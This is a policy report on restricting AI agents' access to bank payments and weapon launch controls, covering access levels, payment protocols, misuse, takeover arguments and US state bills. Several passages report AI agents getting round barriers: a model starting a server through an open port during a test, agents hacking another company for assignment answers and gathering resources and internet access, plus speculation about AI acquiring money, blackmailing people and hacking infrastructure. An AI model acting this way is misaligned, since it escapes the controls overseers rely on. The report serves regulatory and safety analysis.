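# Limiting AI systems' connections to banking and weapons: what regulation could achieve and what it would require

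## What it means to limit an AI system's connections

Limiting an AI system's connections means restricting which outside systems it can operate. A bank does this when it refuses payment instructions from AI software, and an army does it when it keeps its targeting software off the circuit that fires the missile. The bank or army applies the restriction, and the software remains as capable as before. Some lawmakers, banks and campaigners want such restrictions for banking and weapons. US banks began blocking AI agents in 2026, and bills on military AI are pending.

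The idea has gained ground because people now use AI for more than the text a chatbot produces. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, with little or no human direction of each step. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, describes an agent as software that a person gives a job to in plain English. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four UK regulators, similarly distinguishes standard generative AI, which responds to queries, from agentic systems, which can assess goals, plan the work and carry it out, according to A&O Shearman's summary, *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI* (2026).

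### Capability, access and authority

An AI system's capability is what it could do if someone gave it the tools and permissions. Its access is the tools, credentials and permissions it holds, however it obtained them. A connection is any route by which the system's output causes a payment, a trade or a use of force. The route can be either technical, such as a link from the software to a bank's payment interface, or legal, such as a signed mandate that requires a broker to treat the software's orders as the client's own.

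Other publications use terms differently from this report. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, uses "capability" for how well an agent performs on benchmark tests and "autonomy" for how far it acts without its user. A bank can learn little about its exposure from either, because a mediocre agent with a customer's password can empty the account, while even a highly capable agent has to find another way in if it has no credentials.

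The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), which regulates finance in the Dubai International Financial Centre, published *Frontier and agentic AI* in 2026. The research paper, which covers cyber resilience and sets no rules, distinguishes between capability, access and intended authority. It focuses on the deployed system, whereas many discussions of AI risk focus on the model. It examines what the system can reach, what authority it holds and which critical operations it can affect. Under this approach, a model that is harmless in a bank's call centre can be dangerous in its treasury.

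Intended authority, the third of DFSA's terms, is what the people responsible meant the system to do. It can be narrower than access, and OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example. An agent that processes a company's invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing them. The vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, so every technical check passes. But renewing the subscription means signing a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

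A bank can observe what an AI system has access to, because the bank issues the credentials and sets the limits, but it can't observe what the customer meant to allow. A public rule can therefore govern access fairly directly, but it can limit the system to what the customer intended only where someone has written that intention down in a form the bank's software can check.

### One payment, step by step

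Suppose a customer tells an agent to pay a plumber's bill of £300. The language model at the core of the agent produces only text, in this case a structured request containing the name of a payment tool, the plumber's account details and the amount. No money moves unless another program reads the request.

When an AI model requests a payment, another program reads the request. Engineers call this program the harness. It connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the machine it runs on. The harness matches the request to a payment tool and runs the tool, a step known as the tool call. A rule could require developers to leave payment tools out of the harness. This would be easy to do, but the limit would be weak. As OpenAI notes, a harness can run on the user's own device, and a customer whose harness has no payment tool can install another that has one.

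Next the tool needs a credential, which is the bank's evidence that the request comes from someone entitled to make it. The crude method is to hand over the customer's own username and password. The bank may then see what looks like an ordinary logged-in customer. Chia Der Jiun, who heads the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), said in November 2026 that some users were already sharing their login details this way and that he would advise against it (Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*). The alternative is a delegated credential, a login or token issued to the agent itself that names its principal (the person or firm it acts for) and limits what it may do. A rule can forbid shared passwords and require delegated credentials, but banks would also have to act, because a customer whose bank offers no proper channel for agents can only share a password.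 Chia also said that many institutions have yet to set up terms or channels for agents.

The request now reaches the bank, which is the gatekeeper, the body that controls entry to a critical system. The bank's software verifies the credential, checks the balance and any limits, screens for fraud and sanctions, and then accepts, rejects or holds the payment. If it accepts, it debits the customer's account and sends a message through a payment network. The plumber's bank credits the plumber, and the two banks settle what they owe each other.

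The check before the debit looks like the best place for a rule, because every instruction to pay from that account has to pass it, whichever model or harness produced the instruction. After the debit, the bank can do little more than ask for the money back. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), with a group of financial institutions and technology companies, published a framework for agents in finance that shows what such a check might contain. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the reason for the framework is that these agents act too fast for people to intervene in practice. Its "disposition engine" sorts every proposed action before it takes effect. Fintech News Singapore reports that the engine can approve the action for automatic execution, reject it, send it to a person for review, or allow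 it but flag it for monitoring. An audit log then records the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome.

A card purchase takes a longer route, with more parties in a position to refuse. Its designers never planned for agents: today's payment systems, as AP2 puts it, assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. AP2 is a protocol for purchases by agents, announced in September 2025, and its specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, sets out who must check what:

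1. The user signs a mandate, a digital statement of what the agent may buy and pay, on a screen that has to run on fixed code with no language model behind it.
2. The credential provider, which holds the user's means of payment, verifies the mandate before it releases anything the agent can pay with.
3. The merchant verifies that the agent has authority to buy this particular basket.
4. The merchant's payment processor verifies that the payment credential covers this basket and no other.

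The mandate contains a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the checkout that the merchant signed. If the agent changes the goods or the price after the user has approved them, the fingerprints no longer match and the purchase fails. A rule could apply to any of the four checks, but they may not provide four independent chances to refuse a purchase because, under the specification, one company can play several or all of the roles.

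### One weapon engagement, step by step

Suppose a drone is watching a road. Its sensor, a camera, sends back video. In the classification step, software picks out an object in the video, labels it an armoured vehicle and gives the label a confidence score. A second program compares the label with the location, other intelligence and the weapons within range, then makes a recommendation by putting the vehicle on a list with a suggested munition. An officer considers whether the strike is lawful and within orders, and who else is near the road, then gives or withholds authorisation. If the officer authorises the strike, an operator or a fire-control computer sends the launch command. After this step, called release, it may be impossible to call the weapon back.

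A rule can cut this chain at several points. A cut after classification would let AI label images and do nothing more. A cut after recommendation would limit AI to decision support, which a person is meant to weigh before acting, and would require human approval before a strike takes effect. A cut between authorisation and release can be physical, with a launch circuit that responds only to a switch no software can operate. One advantage of a physical cut is that an inspector can look at the wiring.

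Authorisation can also come before classification. A commander can activate a weapon for a certain area and period, and the weapon then finds its own targets. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so nobody intervenes between classification and release. A rule can then apply only to the activation, its limits of area and time, and the kill switch, a control that stops an automated system at once.

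The two chains also differ in who controls the steps. The plumber's £300 passes through at least one bank and usually two, and each has its own reasons to refuse a bad payment. A strike normally stays within one military from camera to launch, so the gatekeeper and the user are the same organisation, and a law on military connections has to restrain the state that passed it.

### Four levels of access

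Most proposed limits fall somewhere between a total ban and no limit at all, so it helps to have a scale.

| Level of access | With a bank account | With a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Sees balances and past payments | Sees sensor feeds and maps |
| Propose for approval | Prepares a payment that the customer confirms | Recommends a target that an officer authorises |
| Act within a cap | Pays known billers up to a monthly sum | Fires at incoming missiles inside a set zone while the crew has switched it on |
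| Act freely | Pays anyone any amount | Chooses targets, time and place |

A level applies to one agent and one kind of action, so the same agent can have read-only access to a savings account and permission to pay household bills with a £200 cap.

Financial regulators see the move from read-only access to taking actions as the largest step. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions at speed and scale. Read-only access still carries some risk, because an agent that can read an account can leak what it reads, and nobody can reliably undo a leak.

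AP2 implements the two middle levels in working software. Its "human present" mode is proposing for approval, since the user sees the final basket and price and signs for exactly that. Its autonomous mode is a cap, since the user signs a set of constraints in advance, the agent later signs the purchase with its own key, and the parties downstream check the purchase against the constraints. This mode resembles the commander who activates a weapon for an area and a period, because in both cases the person approves a range of possible actions without seeing the one that follows.

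Caps need careful drafting. OpenAI suggests asking what an agent's "maximum completed effect" is, meaning the most consequential thing it can do before someone else has to make a decision. If an agent can spend up to £200 per payment and make any number of payments, its maximum completed effect is to spend the whole balance. AP2 partly addresses this by forbidding an agent to reuse an advance approval unless the first purchase attempt was turned down. But the specification makes the shopping agent responsible for following this rule, even though it elsewhere treats that agent as a potential attacker, so a prudent credential provider would keep its own count of how often each approval is used.

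Researchers have published several scales of their own, and a drafter who borrows from them should copy the definitions rather than the labels. The closest match is in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which runs from A0 (observe only) through A1 (recommend), A2 (act after approval) and A3 (act alone within bounds) to A4 (pass bounded authority on to other agents). But in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), A3 means an agent that works under human supervision and that a person can interrupt. A statute permitting "level A3" would therefore allow quite different things depending on which paper its drafter used. The word "approver" can also mislead. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses it for a level at which the agent turns to the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or meets a condition that calls for approval.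 The agent does everything else without asking, so this level would be nearer to the cap in the table above.

The four-level scale leaves open how a spending cap should apply at the A4 level. If an agent with a £200 cap can hand its authority to ten others, the cap has to cover the combined spending of all eleven. Otherwise, they could spend £2,200 in total.

### Limits on training, computing power and release

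Other proposals for restraining AI would restrict the model itself, before it is connected to anything. A limit on training forbids developers to build systems above some threshold, or to train them in some skill. A limit on computing power restricts chips and data centres, on the reasoning that training the largest models requires a great many of them. A limit on release lets the developer build the model but controls who may have it.

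A limit on connections restricts what an AI system can reach, whatever model it uses. It applies equally to models trained by foreign companies, models that existed before the law, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Once people have copies of an open-weight model, its developer cannot recall it, so limits on release come too late, but a bank can still decline its payments. Companies already distinguish between what their own software can do and what it is allowed to do. The "allowed autonomy level" in *Separating Capability from Permission* depends on how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume for an application, which is separate from how capable the application is.

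Limiting connections requires continuing upkeep. No bank has to guard against a dangerous system that nobody has built, but once one exists, every gatekeeper has to keep guarding against it as AI systems improve. The burden also moves from a small number of AI developers to a very large number of banks, brokers and military units, most of which know less about AI. On the other hand, a connection rule is easy to adjust. A regulator that finds read-only access too strict can let systems submit proposals for approval next year and make small capped payments the year after, then tighten the rule again if the results are bad.

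### Why banking and weapons

Advocates single out banking and weapons because mistakes in these fields are hard to reverse and because each field already has gatekeepers. Singapore's IMDA, the government agency for digital technology and media, lists reversibility among the main factors in an agent's risk, along with the scope of its actions and its autonomy. It advises organisations to limit agents' access to tools and external systems. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and how practical it is to roll back, not on who approved it. A customer's confirmation may make a wrong payment less likely, but the money is just as hard to recover if the payment goes through.

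How easily an action can be reversed varies much more in banking than with weapons. A cardholder who disputes a charge often gets the money back, but a customer who transfers money to a fraudster often can't recover it once the fraudster has moved it on.

Banking and weapons already have gatekeepers. Banks must identify their customers and screen payments, and armed forces have rules about who may order fire. A limit on connections can add a duty to these bodies, whereas a limit on training requires regulators to monitor something few of them have monitored before. The same reasoning applies beyond banks and armies. *Separating Capability from Permission* gives, as its standard example of an irreversible action, an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process, and a chemical plant has an operator who decides what connects to its controls.

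## What such a limit can and cannot prevent

Drafters of a limit on connections have to decide which danger it should prevent: an agent may make a mistake while doing what its user asked, a person may use an agent to steal or to attack someone, or an agent may pursue a goal that nobody gave it. A bank that declines payments from AI software stops the payment in all three cases. An agent that has misread a bill usually won't look for another route afterwards, but a thief will, and an agent with a goal of its own might.

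### Mistakes

A limit on connections works best against mistakes. Suppose an agent asked to pay a plumber's £300 bill adds a zero. With read-only access, it couldn't pay anyone. If it had to propose the payment to the customer, the customer might spot the extra zero. A £500 cap would stop the £3,000 payment, but not a £300 payment to the wrong plumber. Such rules are fairly easy to write because the bank doesn't need to know how capable the model is or why it went wrong.

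People will still act on some AI mistakes. A customer whose agent can only read the account may copy the agent's wrong figure into the payment form, and an officer may authorise a strike on a bus that software has mislabelled as a troop carrier.

Customers can also get around a limit on bank access by having their agents use cryptocurrency. Opening a bank account takes identity documents, but a person or a program can create a cryptocurrency wallet without any. The position paper *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) argues that agents with cryptocurrency can do harm in ways that agents with ordinary money can't, because of four properties of blockchains, the shared ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run. Roughly, no authority controls the ledger, nobody can alter a completed entry, users appear under addresses instead of names, and strangers can trade without trusting each other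 or a middleman. If an agent adds a zero to a cryptocurrency payment, the customer has no bank to call for help. A ban strict enough to push people out of banks and into cryptocurrency could therefore make such mistakes more expensive.

### Misuse

People who misuse AI agents often already have all the access they need. A fraudster has bank accounts, or knows people who will lend him theirs, and uses the agent to pick victims, write messages and keep the conversations going. The victim then pays from her own account with her own password, so the bank's check for AI software does not detect the fraud.

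The limit helps when a criminal needs software to move the money, for instance to spread it through hundreds of accounts before the victim notices. If banks refuse AI agents, he has to use people, who are slower and expect to be paid. He may also switch to cryptocurrency, where a fraud can run as a smart contract, a program that executes automatically on a blockchain. If the agent behind the contract also has no single host, there may be no way to take down either one.

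Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, argue that AI will change society slowly because organisations are slow to adopt it. They concede that this doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out their remedy, which is resilience, meaning the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Someone who gets an AI model to help with a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so Kapoor and Narayanan propose that suppliers screen orders for synthetic biology and that access to dangerous materials be tracked.

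The supplier in this example is a gatekeeper, like a bank, but it checks the order whether or not the customer used AI. A drafter worried mainly about fraud could likewise require checks on suspicious payments, whether or not AI was involved. Those checks would catch the victim's transfer to the fraudster at least some of the time. A ban on AI agents would never catch it, because the victim makes the transfer.

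Limits on connecting AI to weapons would also prevent some kinds of misuse but not others. An army's rules on connections can't stop a militia from fitting AI to its own drones, because the militia isn't bound by them. They can stop an insider, such as an officer who wants to carry out an unlawful strike. The officer would normally need other people to go along with it, and software that could do their jobs would remove that obstacle.

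### Goals nobody gave the agent

The best-known argument that AI systems will acquire goals of their own comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the argument begins with how developers train a model. They start with billions of random numbers and repeatedly adjust each one according to whether it made the right answer more or less likely, rather than writing the model's goals themselves. This selects for good behaviour during training, but many different inner drives could produce that behaviour.

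Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution. People who liked sweet things ate energy-rich food and survived, but their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and contains no energy. An AI system with more power than it had in training could satisfy its drives in ways just as far from what its developers intended. It could harm people without hating them, just as people destroy orangutans' habitat because they want the land.

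Such a system would need money and helpers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to pay people, or to steal secrets and blackmail them, and later to hack infrastructure and take control of robots. A bank that refuses AI agents closes one of these routes, but one of their examples casts doubt on how much that achieves. A language model posting on X as @Truth_Terminal asked its audience for funds to hire a server, and by September 2025 it held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from donations. The example is weakened by the fact that people gave the model its account on X and chose to send the money, but a ban on bank accounts would not have prevented the donations.

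Weapons are harder for an AI system to get than money, because online supporters can't send it missiles. If an army keeps AI disconnected from its launch controls, the system would have to persuade someone inside the army to help it, or corrupt the information officers use to choose targets.

Agents can also get around barriers while pursuing a goal that someone gave them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. The programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers, but the model found an open port, started the server without being asked and completed the task. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in the break-ins of July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked another company to find the answers to an assignment. Anyone drafting a limit therefore can't assume that an agent with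 an innocent task will give up when a bank refuses its request.

### Harms that need neither a bank nor a weapon

Even perfect limits on AI systems' connections to banking and weapons would leave many harms possible. An AI system could still persuade people, attack computers over a network, or blackmail someone by email. It can also do damage through ordinary conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "AI psychosis" among chatbot users surprised most observers.

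Researchers disagree about how much harm AI could do through persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This may not matter much for fraud, because a program that is only as persuasive as a competent salesman can still hold thousands of conversations at once.

Cyberattacks are a greater threat to a limit on connections, because a successful attack on a bank can give an AI system the access that the bank refused it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect trouble for hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies, many of which have poor defences. They recommend using AI to find weak points before attackers do and paying security experts to report them. They point out that automated tools, which anyone could download, have for years found software flaws on a scale no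 person could match, and that defenders put these tools to good use. But they admit that for a time in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

### The case for limiting power

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into controls outside the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet and reject the view of it as a separate species. They care less about a system's intelligence than about its power, meaning its ability to change its environment.

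In their newsletter, they argue that benefits and harms come about when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that people can intervene at each of the many steps between the two. They add that many of the limits on an AI system's power, such as its lack of a bank password, lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They conclude that people can control AI without first aligning it (giving it the right goals), and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

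People who want to regulate uses of AI point out that no model has emptied a bank account without being connected to one, and that a rule about payments leaves everyone free to use the same model for homework or medical research. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) distinguishes the two by observing that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's power came largely from the people who carried out his orders, and banks and armies can refuse to carry out an AI system's orders.

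Kapoor and Narayanan's case against restricting models is mostly about enforcement. Nuclear non-proliferation has been enormously costly but enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI. By their estimate, publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so a government trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, then online access to the rest, then perhaps research. They point out that the US government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the controls, and encryption later made online banking possible.

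In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, but they wouldn't necessarily welcome every limit on connections. They criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to limit AI adoption to protect them. They write that slowing change can provide valuable time but becomes harmful once the aim is to preserve the status quo. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

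Opponents of new limits can argue that restricting agents' access to bank accounts would serve banks at their customers' expense. An agent could pay bills on time for someone too ill to manage them, or move savings to whichever bank pays the most interest. A bank that earns money from idle savings has its own reasons to keep such an agent out, and a law requiring it to do so would give it an excuse. This seems to be a good argument for caps and review dates, but a weaker one against having any limit, since a customer can get most of the benefit from an agent that asks before it pays a stranger.

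Weapons need separate consideration because Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay expressly excludes military AI. Opponents of limits on AI in weapons would point to defences against incoming missiles, where the crew could die if a person had to approve each shot.

### The case for limiting the model

Yudkowsky and Soares think that control from outside will fail against a sufficiently capable system, so nobody should build one. They don't claim to know how it would win. They compare the situation to a game against Stockfish, a strong chess program, where people can predict that it will beat a human without being able to predict its moves. In their view, even a system about as clever as a moderately gifted genius would be enough, because it could copy itself at once, think much faster than people and work without rest.

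*The Problem*, by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues at MIRI (2025), argues that nothing stops AI progress at the human level and that there may be little warning. It cites the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one to the strongest. Defences that a bank tested against this year's agents could be badly out of date by next year.

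Limiting the model would require extensive oversight and coordination. MIRI (2024) proposed an "off-switch" for AI development, for which governments would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a small number of monitored sites, and agree in advance on who would order a shutdown and how. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) argues more cautiously that even limited or temporary restraint could help significantly, but that its advocates should accept that the drawbacks may sometimes outweigh the benefits.

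Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a legal limit on the model itself. They announced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 3 September 2026. Their summary defines superintelligence as a system that exhibits, or could easily be modified to exhibit, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition also covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

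Neither definition depends on access, so a model on an isolated computer, with no bank account or weapon, would be illegal if it were capable enough. The Act would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. The United States would seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence, and would use tools such as export controls.

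The first definition may be too broad, because it could cover models already on sale, depending on which people and tasks the agency chose for the comparison. The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a higher bar, systems that "surpass human intelligence". It also lists the ability to subvert shutdown commands as a ground for the ban, whereas under the summary the agency would have that capability removed. The sponsors had not released the full text on the day of the announcement, and their press release called the legislation "forthcoming", although MeriTalk reported it as introduced.

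The capabilities that the Act would have developers remove include carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Removing this one would directly help a limit on connections, because a bank can much more easily refuse a connection to a model that can't break in. But models can use the same skill to find the flaws that the bank needs to repair.

In *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes that developers build "Tool AI", which he believes could provide almost everything people want from AI, and avoid systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Of those three properties, a limit on connections restricts only autonomy.

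### Whether a system can open its own connections

For someone drafting a limit on connections, the dispute comes down to whether an AI system can open a connection for itself. If an agent can use only the credentials that people give it, a bank can keep it out by refusing it a connection, however capable the model is. If the agent can get in without being given credentials, the limit holds only if the bank's software and staff can stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor's external controls consist of software and people, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable system to get past both.

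The events of 2026 support Yudkowsky and Soares's view on software. Models from OpenAI got into another company's systems while they were still being tested, which also counts against the view that harm begins only with deployment. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) stress in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that the agents worked together to acquire resources and internet access. But a bank with a full security team is presumably a harder target. MeriTalk also reports that, in Meta's case, a misconfigured test had given the model its internet access.

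There is less evidence about people. In 2002 Yudkowsky ran an experiment in which a person playing an AI locked in a box had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out. The gatekeepers knew that the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous, and it had nothing of value to offer them. According to The Spectator, at least two let it out anyway. Nobody stood to lose any money in the role-play, so it is weak evidence about how bank staff would behave, but it is a reason not to make a limit depend on one person's refusal.

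Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks where success is easy to verify and what it can do on open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They think this bears on whether AI can soon improve itself unaided, and Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if it can. The gap is less reassuring for a bank, because success at breaking into a computer system is easy to verify. The login either works or it doesn't. So even on their account of AI progress, the ability to open connections could be among the skills that improve fastest.

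A legislature that is worried about mistakes can go ahead without settling whether agents could evade the limit, since an agent that adds a zero to a payment by mistake isn't trying to evade it. If the legislature is also worried about agents with their own goals, refusing them credentials isn't enough. It would have to limit the model as well, or require barriers that software can't operate, such as a hand-operated switch in a launch circuit, so that the system would have to persuade or deceive whoever controls the switch.

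## Defining the systems, actions and connections covered

A legislature that wants to keep AI away from bank accounts and weapons has to define which systems the limit covers, which actions it forbids, and how directly a system's output must lead to an action to count as a connection. A law with careless definitions can shut down cash machines or fail to cover targeting software.

### Systems

The widest option is to cover all automation. The drafter then doesn't have to define AI, and nobody can escape the limit by arguing about how their software works. But the limit would also cover standing orders, such as automatic monthly rent payments, which few legislatures would want to ban.

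A limit on machine learning covers programs that get their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. It includes trained fraud filters and credit-scoring models but not standing orders. It also excludes hand-written trading programs, which can lose money just as fast as trained ones. The limit is hard to enforce because a bank that receives an order can't see how the sender's program arrived at it. A language model can even write a short script of fixed rules and have the script make the payments.

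The narrowest option covers only general-purpose agents, which people can set to almost any task. This targets the new technology and exempts fraud filters and trading programs. But it would also exclude most military systems, because armies tend to buy targeting software for one job. A developer could also limit an agent to paying bills, then argue that it was no longer general-purpose.

### Actions

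A drafter can list forbidden actions by type, such as payments, trades, loans and missile launches. Bank staff can follow a list like this, but an AI agent can sometimes get the same result through an action that isn't on it. For example, an agent barred from making payments could change the account number stored for a customer's plumber, so that the customer's next payment to the plumber goes to a different account.

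Software can easily check a threshold in pounds, provided the threshold applies to the total as well as to each payment. The threshold is only a rough guide to harm, since losing £300 is a nuisance to one customer and a month's food to another. It also has no obvious equivalent for weapons.

Reversibility is closer to what matters, but often nobody knows at the time whether an action is reversible. A drafter could use the payment method as a stand-in for reversibility, with looser rules for card purchases than for bank transfers and cryptocurrency.

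For weapons, the natural test is whether the action can kill. That test excludes surveillance drones and probably an interceptor that destroys a missile over the sea. Switching off a radar kills nobody directly, but it may let through an aircraft that then kills people. A limit that covers only actions meant to kill would not cover switching off the radar, while one that covers every action that could foreseeably lead to a death would include much of what an army does.

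The drafter also has to decide whether stopping something counts as an action. A fraud filter that freezes a customer's wages can leave them unable to pay the rent, even though it sends no money.

### Connections

The narrowest definition of a connection is direct control, where the software's output triggers a payment or a weapon launch with no person in between. An engineer can check for this by tracing the circuit or the code. But a company can easily get round the definition by hiring a clerk to press "approve" four hundred times an hour, because a person then approves each payment.

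A wider definition also covers advice that people routinely follow, but how often they accept it doesn't show whether they check it. A clerk who accepts 99 recommendations out of 100 may not be reading them, or may have a very good tool. A better test is whether the clerk had the information, time and authority to refuse. Applying that test takes evidence, most of which the clerk's employer holds.

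### Ohio House Bill 469

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thad Claggett introduced in September 2025, defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning and problem solving. The definition covers both software that follows fixed rules and software that works from data. The bill would prevent the law from recognising AI systems as "legal entities capable of owning, controlling, or holding title to" property, including financial accounts and digital assets. It would attribute any assets AI systems generate or manage to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation".

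The clause that uses the word "controlling" only stops the law from recognising an AI system as an entity that can control property. It does not ban AI from running a bank account. An agent that pays a plumber from its user's account needs no such recognition, because the account and the money are the user's and the bank acts on the user's credential. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the official summary for legislators, reads the clause the same way, listing "owner, controller, or title holder" alongside spouse and company director as statuses that an AI system may not have. The attribution clause also covers assets that an AI system has "managed", which would make little sense if the bill had forbidden AI to manage any.

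To stop the agent, HB 469 would have to require banks to refuse the agent's instructions. It contains no such requirement, and its property clause carries no penalty.

Denying AI title to property does matter when an agent seems to have money of its own. Under Ohio's clause, the cryptocurrency that donors sent to @Truth_Terminal would belong to whoever was responsible for the model. This works only if a court can identify that person, and the clause is harder to apply if there are several, because different companies may develop, deploy and operate the same system. Read literally, the clause could also give a customer's savings to the firm whose software invests them. A court would probably reject that reading, but a drafter could remove the doubt by adding that people keep what they already own.

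Two other clauses of HB 469 come closer to limiting what AI does with an account. One makes the owner or user responsible for harm caused by an AI system's "operation, output, or recommendation". The other requires owners to oversee any system whose outputs or recommendations could reasonably affect property or public safety. The bill therefore covers advice in its liability provisions but not in its property provisions. A customer whose AI agent emptied the account might be able to sue the company that supplied the agent, but only after the money had gone. The company could then reply that the customer was an "owner" too, since the bill's definition includes anyone who operates the system.

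Claggett intended Ohio's bill banning AI personhood to address liability. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) describes the bill as an attempt to outlaw "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence. TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI firms, objected that the bill's definition of AI could cover any data-driven or rules-based software. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University and was more sympathetic to the bill, noted that it would cover spellcheck and GPS navigation.

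Stricter prohibitions need a more careful definition of AI. A definition this broad does little harm in the property clause, because nobody needs a spellchecker to own property, but in a ban on moving money it could stop automated payments such as standing orders.

Claggett told Evans that he would tighten the definition, but by August 2026 the committee had neither amended the bill nor voted on it. The last hearing listed on the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* committee page was on 13 November 2025. A year later, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that the state was unlikely to pass any AI regulation before lawmakers' December deadline. The bill will probably lapse with the session.

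### Other state bills

State laws that deny AI personhood don't stop an agent from using a customer's password, because the agent doesn't need to be a person to use it. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states whose legislatures have introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted theirs between 2022 and 2024. In April 2026, Tennessee enacted a law that, according to FastDemocracy, excludes AI, algorithms, software programs and any type of machine from the definition of "person". Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2, but LegiList's *HB 3546* page shows it still awaiting further action after 21 April.

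In his Regulatory Review essay, Tony Rost complains that none of these laws has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. He is concerned that AI might one day have inner experience. A limit on connections could also use an expiry date, because any definition of AI written in 2026 may fit the systems of 2030 badly.

The Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012* has almost the same clause on financial accounts as Ohio's bill, but its definition of AI adds a second condition. The system must also perform inference, learning or decision-making autonomously, in ways that "materially influence real-world decisions or actions", so the definition probably excludes spellcheckers.

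The Missouri bill would also deny AI final authority over matters requiring fiduciary judgment (judgment that someone must exercise on another's behalf), such as "approval of material transactions". A company's software could prepare a large payment, but a person would have to approve it. This provision restricts what AI does with money as well as what it can own, although it seems not to cover household accounts and the bill doesn't define "material".

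NetChoice, a technology trade association, opposed the bill in testimony to a Missouri House committee (Bos, 2026, *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*). It objected that "developer" included anyone who substantially modified a system, so a company that fixed a security flaw could become liable for everything that followed. The committee substitute covers only changes that alter a system's capabilities, risk profile or intended uses. This answers part of the objection, but security fixes are meant to change the risk profile, so they could still be covered. The bill did not pass. UnGovr's *Missouri* page lists only one AI provision that passed the legislature in 2026, a ban on advertising AI as able to provide therapy.

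### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines AI more narrowly than Ohio's bill. Its definition covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people. The definition therefore includes a trained fraud filter but not a standing order.

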